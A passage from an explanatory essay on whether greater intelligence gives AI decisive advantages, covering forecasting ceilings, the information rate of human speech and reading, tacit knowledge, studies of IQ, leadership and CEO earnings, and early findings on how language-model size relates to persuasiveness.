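To clearly refute Narayanan and Kapoor, AI would have to beat a cooperating team of superforecasters, equipped with simple software, on several hundred geopolitical questions. People would also have to agree on how large a lead would be meaningful, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not specify. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, has begun a more relevant comparison. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares predictions from three AI companies with those of experts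 and the Metaculus community, though the experts' predictions cover only six events.

### What 160 teams could not predict

The Fragile Families Challenge is one of the best demonstrations that better analysis can add very little. Matthew Salganik and colleagues, who published the results in 2020, used data from a study that had followed thousands of American children from birth. They gave researchers nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, collected by the time the child was nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted.

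In all, 160 teams submitted valid predictions, many using machine learning. Salganik and colleagues scored them on a scale where 0 means no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 means perfect. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression with four variables did almost as well. The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

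Returns to better analysis were small here, but the best score isn't the highest possible. Ian Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out why their lives had been hard to predict. Some of the error was irreducible because the data left out things that mattered, or because important events happened after the child turned nine. Some was learning error, which arises when there are too few cases to learn how the variables are related. A few thousand families may be too few to learn what a rare combination of circumstances does to a child, however good the algorithm. Data on millions of families might reduce learning error, even with the same variables.

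The Challenge is only indirect evidence about geopolitical forecasting, because its teams had to work with a fixed data file, while a political forecaster can look for more information, such as an Ethiopian election result.

### Looking for the ceiling

Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 paper on prediction markets, thinks people may already be close to the limit of forecasting accuracy. He and his colleagues found that markets were only 3% more accurate than simple statistical models at predicting sports and 6% more accurate for film revenues. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander disputes what this implies. Sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, so their games are unusually hard to predict. In the sports data, markets improved on a 50% guess by 0.04 Brier points, while Metaculus's professionals improve on an uninformed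 guess by 0.13, so the limit evidently depends on the kind of question.

Alexander gives odds of about 70 to 30 that AI will far surpass top humans. He guesses how much improvement is still possible from the size of past improvements, such as the gain from statistical models to markets, or chess programs' lead over grandmasters. He estimates that when a market gives 50% to an event that will happen, the best possible AI would on average give it between 54% and 62%. He admits that the method is rough, and the analogies don't measure anything about politics.

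These gains are larger than they sound. Suppose the market's probability is 50% on every question. A well-calibrated forecaster who said 64% on half of the questions and 36% on the other half would give an average probability of 54% to the events that happen. Her Brier score would be 0.23, compared with the market's 0.25. To average 62%, she would have to say about 75% or 25%, and her score would be about 0.19.

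Trading profits could show that market prices don't reflect all available information. The Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. But with fair bets, up to about one trader in 55,000 could multiply their money that much by luck, and Kalshi has far more than 55,000 traders. FutureSearch has gained 6% on a $100,000 portfolio since June, but a few months of modest profit is also weak evidence.

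Disagreement between good forecasters offers a more direct measure. If two of them give probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the Brier score of their average forecast is always lower than the average of their two scores by

(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²/4

If two top forecasters have the same information and typically differ by 20 percentage points, averaging their forecasts would improve on their mean score by 0.01, so there must be at least that much room for improvement. Researchers can calculate this minimum before anyone knows the outcome. In Metaculus's spring tournament, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, while groups of two to ten bots scored around −2. This suggests that the best bot was missing something, though the difference may be noise.

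Agreement is harder to interpret, because forecasters can share a blind spot or copy the same market price. The evidence for a ceiling would be stronger if AI systems with different designs all stopped improving at about the same score on new questions, even as they got better at other kinds of reasoning. If their accuracy then rose when researchers gave them better polls or private documents, that would show that the data had been limiting it.

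## How much information speech and writing can carry

Someone who knows more than other people, such as a forecaster with better information, can help or persuade them only by communicating. Speech and writing are slow, which might limit how much even a very intelligent agent can convey.

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, showed in 1948 how to calculate a channel's capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably. Suppose a telegraph line carries ten symbols a second, each a 0 or a 1, and noise flips one symbol in ten at random. Shannon's formula gives a capacity of

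1 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53

bits per symbol, or 5.3 bits per second. He proved that at any rate below this, a sender who builds the right redundancy into her messages can make errors as rare as she likes. Above it, nobody can, however clever their code.

### The entropy of English

To apply this to language, we need to know how many bits a letter carries. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each would carry about 4.75 bits. But some letters are much more common than others, and a reader who has just seen a "q" learns almost nothing from the "u" that follows. The entropy of English is the average number of bits each letter gives a reader who predicts it as well as possible from the preceding text.

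Letter frequencies alone bring the figure down to about 4.0 bits, and tables of three-letter combinations bring it down to 3.1. Shannon had no tables for longer combinations, so he relied on fluent speakers, who know a great deal about which letters are likely to come next. In the experiments in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (Shannon, 1951), a subject guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time and learned the right answer after each mistake. In one passage of 129 letters and spaces, the subject guessed 89 correctly. Most of the mistakes came at the start of words and syllables, where the text could continue in more ways.

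In another version, the subject guessed until he found the right letter, and Shannon recorded how many guesses it took. When the subject knew the preceding 100 letters, his first guess was right 80% of the time.

These counts put limits on the entropy. Suppose the first guess is right 80% of the time, and the second, third, fourth and fifth are each right 5% of the time. If the odds are the same at every letter, the entropy is

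0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) + 4 × 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 1.12 bits

The same numbers of guesses could also arise if 75% of the letters were certain and the other 25% were an even choice among five. The entropy would then be only 0.25 × log₂ 5, or about 0.58 bits per letter. By this kind of reasoning, Shannon put the entropy of English between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter for a reader who knows the previous 100 letters, which he summarized as roughly one bit.

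Later researchers tried other methods. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) lists an estimate of 1.25 to 1.35 bits from people who bet on the next letter, 1.46 from a program that compresses text, and 1.77 from a program that looks for repeated strings. Compression programs tend to give high figures because an imperfect predictor needs more bits than an ideal one.

Language models, like the people in Shannon's game, predict what comes next in a text. A model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gave the actual next token a probability of 1/8, an efficient code would need three bits for that token. The average number of bits per token over a long text is an upper limit on the true entropy per token.

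In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) calculated this average for four models. With 100 characters of context, the results for web pages fell within Shannon's limits. The models' predictions kept improving slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, whereas Shannon had thought the entropy levelled off at about 100. Some tokens deep in a long document were almost certain. Poems needed more bits, and their entropy did seem to level off. Scheibner and colleagues think their results are consistent with an old conjecture that the entropy per character would fall to zero in an endless text, though it falls much more slowly than the early data suggested. One bit per letter is therefore only a convenient round figure, and a page carries fewer bits for a reader who predicts it better.

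### How fast people talk and read

In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (2019), Coupé, Oh and colleagues recorded 170 people reading aloud in 17 languages, using 15 short texts with the same meaning in every language. They removed pauses longer than 150 milliseconds and counted syllables per second. They used separate written sources to estimate how many bits a syllable carries for a listener who knows the previous syllable in the word. The estimates ranged from 4.8 bits in Basque to 8.0 in Vietnamese. But people speak faster in languages whose syllables carry less information, so the languages differed less in bits per second than in syllables per second. The average was about 39 bits per second, with a standard deviation of 5.

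At that rate, an hour of speech carries about 140,000 bits (39 × 3,600), or 18 kilobytes. A two-megabyte photo takes up as much space as more than 100 hours of speech.

Even 39 bits per second is probably too high, because that estimate accounts only for the previous syllable, and listeners use much more context. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) instead starts from 160 words a minute, a recommended speed for instructional talks. At five letters per word and one bit per letter, that is about 13 bits per second, or 6 kilobytes an hour. Neither figure includes tone of voice, gestures or facial expressions, which may matter a good deal in persuasion.

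Reading is faster than ordinary speech. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average and fiction at 260. By the same conversion, this is about 20 to 22 bits per second. People can also follow speech that is faster than usual. According to *A Lingering Question Addressed*, several studies found that comprehension stays good at up to 275 words a minute. A machine that spoke that fast could convey about 1.7 times as much information per minute as an ordinary lecturer. At much higher speeds, listeners would probably understand less, as do speed readers, who can reach 700 words a minute.

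Typing wastes more of the reader's capacity. In data that The New York Times (2024) describes, people typed 51 words a minute on average, about a fifth of the speed at which others could read the result. An AI that writes as fast as its reader reads can therefore say nearly five times as much as a human typist in the same conversation. It would lose this advantage if someone limited it to a human's typing speed.

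### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister argue that slow communication is part of a more general limit. They estimate that people take in, remember and act on information at about 10 bits per second in a wide range of tasks, while the senses gather around a billion bits per second. They count only the differences that matter to the task. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, a typist's choice of key counts as information, but how hard they press it does not.

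The table compares some of their estimates with the rates for speech and reading.

| Activity | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking | syllables in 17 languages | 39 |
| Silent reading | 238 words a minute, one bit per letter | 20 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 18 |
| Listening | 160 words a minute, one bit per letter | 13 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 12 |
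| Expert typing | 120 words a minute, one bit per letter | 10 |
| Memorising random binary digits | 1,467 digits in five minutes | 5 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | reaction times with different numbers of lights | 5 |

The card, cube and digit figures come from record performances, so most people would be slower. Zheng and Meister also list 30 to 50 bits per second for recognising objects, and 28 to 45 for reading, which they calculate from eye movements. Ten bits per second is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate rather than a precise limit.

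People who seem to take in a whole scene at once may still memorise it slowly. Zheng and Meister discuss an artist who draws detailed cityscapes after a helicopter ride. If he flew for 45 minutes and then correctly drew 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 possible styles, he would have memorised about 10,000 bits, or about 4 bits per second. They also point out that anyone with a photographic memory should win memory contests easily, yet the champions perform at the rates in the table.

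Another objection is that the figure of 10 bits per second leaves out what people do unconsciously. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), but noted that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Paradromics, a brain implant company, calculates that describing a person's posture ten times a second takes about 465 bits per second, using 14 groups of joints with ten positions each. This is an overestimate, because it treats each group's position as independent of the others and of its own position a tenth of a second earlier. Still, controlling a body may well take more than 10 bits per second. The objection matters less for communication, because a listener can't learn a theory through the unconscious control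 of her body.

If the bottleneck is in the brain, better hardware won't remove it. Elon Musk has said his company Neuralink is meant to fix a "bandwidth problem" between people and computers. Zheng and Meister suggest that he use a telephone instead of an implant, because they predict that his brain would communicate through the implant at about 10 bits per second.

Long-term memory appears to be slower still. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer compared people's scores on memory tests with the scores they would have got by guessing, and converted the difference into bits. He estimated that people store roughly two bits per second from text, pictures and other material, or around a billion bits over a lifetime. At that rate, someone who listened to an hour-long lecture would keep about 7,200 bits, or roughly 15% of what she heard at 13 bits per second. This percentage is only a rough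 guide, because Landauer's tests and Zheng and Meister's calculations measure different things.

### How much a few bits can do

Capacity limits how many different messages a sender can choose between, but it doesn't measure how much each one matters. In April 1775, American colonists hung two lanterns in a Boston church tower to signal that British troops were leaving by water. One lantern would have meant they were going by land. If both routes had seemed equally likely, the signal carried only one bit, but it was worth much more to the people watching than an hour of gossip.

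The signal worked because both sides had agreed on its meaning beforehand. Shannon's guessing game shows how shared knowledge reduces the number of bits a message needs. He replaced every letter that the subject guessed correctly with a dash, leaving mostly dashes. An identical twin, who would make exactly the same guesses, could restore the original by guessing each letter, keeping the guess wherever there was a dash, and otherwise copying the letter in the text. Similarly, two engineers who have worked together for years can replace a page of explanation with "the same fault as in March".

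Relying on shared knowledge helps least when the speaker knows far more than the listener. A few words can remind the listener only of what she has already learned, so an agent with a new theory of physics would have to explain the background as well, at perhaps 13 bits per second. It could choose a better order of topics and better examples than a human teacher would, but it could not raise the maximum rate at which the student can take in information.

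Speakers have a lot of room to choose better words. An hour of speech carrying 140,000 bits could be any of about 10^42,000 different messages, and nobody has searched more than a tiny fraction of them for the most convincing one. The gain from a better search depends on how the effects of messages vary. Suppose they follow a bell curve, and the speaker can tell which of her candidate messages will work best. On average, the best of 1,000 would be about 3.2 standard deviations better than a random message, and the best of a million about 4.9, so considering a thousand times as many candidates would improve the result by only about half. The gain would be larger if a few rare messages were far more effective than a bell curve allows.

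The speaker also has to know which message will work, and that depends on the listener. A good teacher finds out what a student has misunderstood by asking questions. The student's answers travel through a slow channel too, but a well-chosen question can save the teacher from explaining what the student already knows.

### Knowledge that is hard to put into words

Some knowledge can hardly be put into words. Michael Polanyi called it tacit knowledge and observed that we know more than we can tell. Noah Smith gives the example of the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for the machines that print advanced computer chips. If one of these mirrors were as big as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. According to Smith, nobody at Zeiss could fully explain how the company makes them so smooth. The skill consists of countless small tricks spread among employees, some of whom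 don't realise what they are doing. He argues that if anyone could write the method down, rivals would have stolen it by now.

The absence of theft is only indirect evidence, because a rival would also need Zeiss's equipment and suppliers. The sociologist Harry Collins found more direct evidence in the early 1970s, when he studied laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded using published papers alone. Those that did succeed had been in personal contact with people who had already built one.

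Part of the difficulty is the number of bits. If Paradromics' figure is roughly right, describing one minute of movement in speech, at 39 bits per second, would take about 12 minutes. But a manual can be as long as its writer likes, so slow speech can't be the whole explanation. A bigger problem is that the expert often doesn't know which details matter, so can't choose what to say.

Recording the work might get around this. Smith imagines a refinery whose employees wear smart glasses and gloves that record everything they do, while an AI looks for small improvements and the company tests them. He thinks this would depend less on the AI's raw intelligence than on its ability to handle large amounts of data quickly. Someone would also have to install the sensors and run the tests.

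### Learning from text alone

A machine that learns only from text might miss what language leaves out. In 2022 the philosopher Jacob Browning and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Meta, made this argument in the magazine *Noema*. They described language as a compressed, low-bandwidth way to transmit information, which works because people already share a non-verbal understanding of the world. They concluded that a system trained on words alone would never come close to human understanding.

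The better reason to believe this is that some facts may be missing from text, however much of it there is. The slowness of language is not a strong reason, because a machine can read far more than a person. Qwen3 8B, one of the models that Scheibner and colleagues tested, was trained on 36 trillion tokens. At the average reading speed Brysbaert found, a person would need roughly 270,000 years of continuous reading to get through them.

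In a 2022 interview, LeCun suggested testing whether language models know that if you push a table, an object on it moves too. He thought that no text explained this because it is too obvious to write down, and he expected that even much larger language models would not learn it. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. They could have read his example by then, but they could also answer variations on it.

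In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that they could estimate the latitude and longitude of places from the internal activity of Llama 2, a model trained on text and never given a map. Text contains many clues about which towns are near each other. The finding shows that a model can recover some spatial facts from words, but not that it can use them reliably. The network that predicted orbits accurately while implying a nonsensical law of gravity is a reason for caution.

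A 2025 study by Qihui Xu and colleagues partly supports Browning and LeCun. It compared how language models and people rated about 4,400 words on many qualities. The models' ratings matched people's fairly well on qualities such as how emotional a word is. The match was weaker for how people see or smell the thing a word names, and weakest for how they use their bodies to interact with it. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people's visual ratings. Systems therefore seem to learn much more from text alone than Browning and LeCun expected, but less about bodies and senses than about other things.

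The best recent models don't provide conclusive evidence on this question, because many of them have also learned from images. Their success in mathematics and programming is also weak evidence, since people in those fields write down most of what matters.

LeCun has since argued that a four-year-old has taken in more data through the eyes than a language model has through text. Whether this is right depends on whether we count the bits the eyes can send or the bits the child uses. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve at 100 million bits per second or less, so one eye could send the brain up to about 6 × 10¹⁵ bits over 16,000 waking hours. That upper limit is about 34 times the size of Qwen3's training text, which comes to about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ bits at one bit per character. But if the child uses only 10 bits per second, the total is about 6 × 10⁸ bits, and the training text contains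 roughly 300,000 times as much.

Both counts are misleading. Most of what the optic nerve carries repeats what it carried a moment earlier, while the 10-bit rate leaves out anything the brain might learn without our noticing. Zheng and Meister doubt that unnoticed learning adds much. They cite experiments in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. Even if a kitten's brain adapted perfectly, it would have learned only that lines fall within a 40-degree range out of a possible 180, which is log₂(180/40), or about two bits. But learning to judge distances or pick up a cup must take more than two bits, and they don't estimate how much.

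### Machines that exchange data directly

These human rates don't apply when one machine sends data to another. A home internet connection of 100 million bits per second can send the 140,000 bits in an hour of speech in 1.4 milliseconds.

Machines can also copy skills that nobody has put into words. Llama 3.2 1B, another model in the tests by Scheibner and colleagues, has 1.23 billion adjustable numbers, which hold what it learned from up to nine trillion tokens. At 16 bits per number, the same connection could send them all in a little over three minutes. A person reading them out at 39 bits per second would need 16 years. A Zeiss engineer cannot copy her skill into a new employee this way.

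The copy works only on a machine that runs the same kind of network, but models with different designs can still exchange text and files much faster than people can. When a model explains something to a person, it is limited by how fast the person can read and understand.

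## Whether more intelligent people gain more influence

People may prefer to follow someone whose reasoning they understand. If so, a very intelligent person could have less influence over a group than a moderately intelligent one. Researchers have looked for this effect in colleagues' ratings of managers, and have studied how test scores relate to income and to becoming a chief executive. These are all imprecise measures of influence, since ratings reflect what colleagues think of a manager and a salary reflects what an employer will pay.

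### Simonton's models

In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed four mathematical models of intelligence and influence, each adding an assumption to the one before. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) explains them using an IQ scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 16. All four assume that intelligence follows a bell curve, and that more intelligent people solve problems better but also speak in a more complicated way.

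In the simplest model, only problem-solving matters, so a person can influence everyone less intelligent than she is. Someone with an IQ of 100 can influence 50% of people, someone with 116 can influence 84%, and someone with 132 can influence 98%. The first 16 IQ points above 100 add 34 percentage points and the next 16 add only 14, so returns diminish, but more intelligence never reduces a person's influence.

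The second model adds the assumption that listeners can't follow someone whose IQ is more than one standard deviation (16 points) above theirs. The speaker therefore influences only people whose IQ is between her own and 16 points lower. This band contains the most people when it runs from 92 to 108, so the ideal IQ is 108.

The third model adds rivals. People more intelligent than the speaker can criticise her ideas and offer better ones, so Simonton subtracts their share of the population. If *z* is the number of standard deviations by which she exceeds the average, and Φ(*z*) is the share of people below that level, her influence is

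[Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z* − 1)] − [1 − Φ(*z*)]

The first bracket is the share of people who are less intelligent than she is but can still follow her, and the second is the share who are more intelligent. The table gives the results for several speakers.

| Speaker's IQ | Less intelligent people who can follow her | More intelligent people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 50% | −16 |
| 108 | 38% | 31% | 7 |
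| 119 | 31% | 12% | 19 |
| 124 | 24% | 7% | 17 |
| 140 | 6% | 1% | 5 |

The peak is at *z* = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2 standard deviations above the average. It depends surprisingly little on how large a gap listeners can cope with. If the widest gap is *g* IQ points and the group's standard deviation is *s*, the same reasoning puts the peak at

*g*/2 + (*s*²/*g*) ln 2

points above the average. Doubling *g* from 16 to 32 moves the ideal IQ only from 119 to about 122.

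The fourth model applies the third to groups that differ in average intelligence, such as juvenile gangs or national parliaments. In a group with an average IQ of 110, the ideal leader would have an IQ of about 129. Simonton expected the ideal leader's IQ to be closer to the group's average when members care mostly about getting along, and further above it when they care mostly about getting a job done.

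### How colleagues rate managers

Antonakis and colleagues tested the fourth model on 379 mid-level managers, most of them from seven multinational companies. The companies chose the raters so that managers couldn't pick their friends. These 2,905 subordinates, peers and bosses anonymously rated the managers on ten kinds of behaviour associated with good leaders, such as inspiring others and setting a strategy, and on three associated with bad ones.

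The managers took the Wonderlic, a 12-minute intelligence test, but only 171 had complete data. Their average IQ was about 111, and Antonakis and colleagues assumed that their subordinates averaged about 106. With a standard deviation of 15, that gives a predicted peak of about 124.

They then fitted a parabola to the ratings, controlling for each manager's personality, age, sex, company and country. Ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell. This pattern was statistically significant for eight of the ten good behaviours, at least by a lenient standard. The theory predicts that ratings for bad behaviours should fall and then rise, but they found no clear effect of intelligence on those ratings.

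The difference between 120 and 124 is within the margin of error. Antonakis and colleagues suggest that these managers' jobs may have depended slightly more on relationships than on tasks. A simpler explanation is that people in one office probably vary less in IQ than the general population. With a standard deviation of 10 instead of 15, the formula above would give a peak of 118.

The decline beyond the peak is less certain. If the managers' scores follow a bell curve, only about 38 of the 171 had an IQ above 120, and about ten were above 128. A parabola has to turn down somewhere, so fitting one to ratings that level off can produce a decline that isn't there. Antonakis and colleagues found one possible outlier, and removing it strengthened the result, but this check doesn't test whether a parabola was the right shape.

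Promotion could also produce a decline in ratings among the most intelligent managers. If companies promote people who are either brilliant or good with others, and few candidates are both, the brilliant managers would get worse ratings on average even if their brilliance did not put anyone off. Controlling for personality should remove some of this effect, but the managers described their own personalities, so the correction may be incomplete.

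Even if the decline is real, it concerns how people see a leader. Antonakis and colleagues point out that the most intelligent US presidents tended to win by the narrowest margins, but that estimates of presidents' intelligence correlate at 0.55 with historians' ratings of their performance. They quote the psychologist Cecil Gibb's remark that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand." They expect the peak to come at a much higher level of intelligence for chief executives, whose work focuses more on tasks, and think there might be no decline for them.

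In 2021, Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris looked for a point of "too much" intelligence. They used four studies that had followed 48,558 people in the United States and Britain, some since 1957, and compared ability in youth with later education, work, health and social life. People with more ability did better on most measures. Where ability was related to an outcome, the relationship was close to a straight line, and nearly all the curves they found were too slight to matter in practice.

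A representative sample of that size should include about 4,400 people with an IQ above 120, compared with the 38 or so managers. This is strong evidence against the popular idea that IQ stops mattering at 120. It doesn't refute Simonton's model, which is about influence within a group, not a person's health or income. As with chess ratings, the straight line also depends on the choice of scale, because test designers assign IQ scores by rank to fit a bell curve.

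### Test scores among top earners

Sweden used to test nearly all young men for military service, so researchers can compare their cognitive scores at 18 or 19 with their earnings decades later. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) did this for 59,000 men in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*. Higher earners generally had higher scores, but above about €60,000 a year the average score stayed level at roughly one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in income. Average scores also levelled off among men in the most prestigious jobs, though less clearly.

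The result did not hold up in neighbouring countries. Terviö's *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023) used very similar records from Finland and found no plateau. Finnish men in the top 1% of earners had an average score at the 80th percentile, 12 percentiles above men at the 90th percentile of earnings. Those men scored only 8 percentiles higher than men at the 80th percentile of earnings, so the relationship got steeper towards the top. Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg later found almost the same pattern in Norway, using data on over 350,000 men in each country. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), some men with high scores earned very little, but almost none of the top earners had very low scores.

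Terviö could not explain why Sweden was different. He suggested that the countries might separate wages from investment income differently, or that future top earners in Sweden might have put less effort into the test. Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023) gave the first idea some support in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*. They found that Swedish men's scores predict their income from capital much better than their earnings from work, so a study of wages alone could miss some of what very able people gain. But when Terviö left business income out of the Finnish data, his results barely changed.

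### Chief executives

Running a large company is a closer measure of influence than earning a high wage. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used the same Swedish military tests to study men who became chief executives. According to Business Insider's *An uncomfortable view on what really makes a CEO successful*, the study covered 26,000 of them, and the median head of a large company was in the top 17% of the population for cognitive ability. That is about one standard deviation above average, or an IQ of 114.

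The tests also assessed non-cognitive ability, the trait on which chief executives differed most from men in other highly skilled professions. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 5% on cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height combined. In a 2014 version of the paper, Adams and colleagues noted that the same group was in the top 0.2% for pay, and that these traits explained less than a quarter of the difference between their pay and everyone else's.

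Among the chief executives, pay rose with the three traits in nearly a straight line, but the correlation was fairly low. Adams and colleagues concluded that the traits seem to be "necessary but not sufficient" for reaching the top. The top 17% of the 1.3 million men in the study is about 220,000 people, so there are far more able men than large companies for them to run.

### How a plateau can arise without a limit on ability

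The average ability of successful people can plateau even when greater ability still improves a person's chances of success, so the plateau is easy to misread. If 1,000 highly able people and 10,000 fairly able people start their careers, and 20% of the first group and 10% of the second become high earners, there will be 200 highly able high earners and 1,000 fairly able ones. If luck alone then gives one in ten high earners an enormous salary, 20 highly able people and 100 fairly able people will get one. Highly able people make up one in six of both the high earners and those with enormous salaries, so average ability has levelled off, but a highly able person was still twice as likely as a fairly able one to get an enormous salary.

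This explanation works only if luck matters more at the top than elsewhere. If luck shifted everyone's position by a random amount drawn from the same bell curve, average ability would keep rising with success, only more slowly. Early success might make luck more important by attracting further opportunities. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a simulation of this by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu. Each simulated person went through a series of trials, and every success made the next one more likely. When this effect was strong, the most successful people were less skilled on average than the moderately successful. Highly skilled people were rare and would have done well without early luck, while some of the many moderately skilled people had a lucky start. Keuschnigg and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, along with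 the advantages of a rich family.

Career choices could have the same effect. If very able people often prefer research or medicine to better-paid work in business, the highest earners will include fewer of them. Keuschnigg's team found that differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their test scores, according to Linköping University (2023). Career choice might also explain why pay rises with ability among Swedish chief executives, who have all chosen the same career, while ability levels off among top earners in general.

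A poor test is a less likely explanation. The Swedish and Finnish armies summarise the results on a nine-point scale whose top mark covers everyone more than 1.75 standard deviations above average, or about 4% of people, so it can't distinguish a good engineering student from a genius. But Terviö got the same curve from much finer scores. He also notes that, in Sweden, the share of men with the top mark fell steeply among the highest 3% of earners. A test that only failed to separate the very able from one another could not cause that fall.

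### The dispute over Barak and Edelman's essay

In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman published an essay arguing that AI may not gain a decisive advantage over people in long-term planning, because the benefits of processing more information soon diminish. Among other evidence, they cited a table that put the average chief executive only about one standard deviation above the mean in cognitive ability. They reasoned that if people were still below the point of diminishing returns, those with far more ability than average should have a distinct advantage as leaders, but they did not seem to.

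One critic replied that intelligence helps in nearly every area of life, and that he expected successful chief executives to be many standard deviations above average. The Swedish data contradict that expectation but don't settle the argument, because Barak and Edelman needed to know how much more likely an extremely able person is to become a chief executive, which can't be worked out from the average ability of chief executives.

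Suppose that chief executives' scores follow a bell curve as wide as the general population's but centred on the cutoff for the top 17%. Each extra standard deviation would then multiply a man's chance of becoming a chief executive by about 2.6, without levelling off, so a man three standard deviations above average would be about 17 times as likely to become one as an average man. Now suppose that the chief executives' average is the same but their scores are only 80% as spread out as the general population's. A man two standard deviations above average would then be about six times as likely as an average man to become a chief executive, and a man three above would be about seven times as likely, so the chances would almost level off.

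Another critic pointed out that, in the same Swedish data, more able chief executives ran larger companies and earned more, although the effect was modest. Barak guessed that the returns to intelligence diminish for chief executives somewhere between two and three standard deviations above average, and that they diminish more than they would for mathematicians. He admitted that this guess was only partly justified.

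The most important objection was that human planning ability may cover only a narrow part of the possible range. Luck and connections could then easily outweigh the differences between people, yet an agent far outside the human range might still have a large advantage. Barak and Edelman accepted that they couldn't rule out a sudden change at, say, the equivalent of an IQ of 1,000, but they saw no evidence for one. They also doubted it on theoretical grounds, because computing has only one such threshold, which a machine crosses when it becomes able to run any program. Beyond that threshold, the complexity of a single part no longer limits the whole system.

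This theoretical argument proves little about planning, because it leaves out how long a computation takes. A home computer from the 1980s could in principle run a modern chess program, given enough memory, but it would lose every game by using up its time. Chess programs went from losing to grandmasters to beating them even when the program starts a piece down, without crossing a new threshold of this kind.

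### Agents outside the human range

Extending the managers' curve beyond the managers gives absurd results. A parabola that peaks at an IQ of 120 would give someone with an IQ of 160 the same rating as someone with an IQ of 80. Simonton's third model has a similar problem. Under it, a speaker ten standard deviations above the average would have no rivals, but her influence would be close to zero because almost nobody could follow her.

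That prediction assumes that intelligent speakers don't simplify what they say. Simonton's reason was that a simplified speech might sound condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. But this problem arises when a speaker addresses a mixed group all at once. An agent that talks to each person separately could give a beginner a plain explanation and an expert a technical one, without either hearing the other's version. Antonakis and colleagues accept that if leaders could simplify their message and still satisfy everyone, the limit on comprehension would no longer matter. Influence in the third model would then be 2Φ(*z*) − 1, which never falls as *z* rises.

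Good human leaders already adjust to their listeners to some extent, but they have time for only a limited number of private conversations. An AI could have far more, though it would still have to learn what each listener already knows, because explanations depend on shared knowledge. Even then, returns would diminish in Simonton's model. A speaker two standard deviations above average would score 95% of the maximum, so a more intelligent speaker could gain little more. But the model counts how many people would accept someone's lead, and persuasion also depends on how far each of them changes their mind. Studying the careers of chief executives can't show this, particularly if human persuaders differ little in skill.

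The Swedish evidence that other things matter besides intelligence is more likely to apply to machines. A chief executive needs a vacancy, investors who trust him and employees who do what he asks, and an AI would need much the same to run a company. More intelligence might help it get them, but the number of large companies, and so of chief executives, would stay the same.

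## Whether larger language models persuade better

Human persuaders may differ too little in skill to show what much greater ability would add. Language models differ far more, from those that can barely stay on topic to the best commercial chatbots. Researchers can give every model the same task and assign people to models at random, so differences in the results come from the models rather than their audiences. Studies usually measure persuasive impact, which is the average shift in people's stated agreement with a position compared with a control group, in percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100.

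### Single messages

In spring 2024, for *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 language models write 720 messages of about 200 words each. Each model wrote three messages on each of ten US political issues, such as voting rights for convicted felons. The researchers then asked 25,982 Americans how much they agreed with a position on one of the issues. Most had just read one of the messages, while the control group had read nothing.

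The smallest model had 70 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. The largest were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose sizes are secret, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each. The researchers trained the other 22 models to follow instructions using the same 10,000 examples, so this training could not explain differences between them.

A message from a model of average size moved opinion by about 5.8 percentage points. Across the models, the relationship with size was roughly

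impact = constant + 1.26 × ln(number of parameters)

A tenfold increase in size therefore adds about 2.9 points (1.26 × ln 10), whatever the model's starting size. Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters adds 2.9 points, but adding the same 63 billion parameters again adds only 0.8 points.

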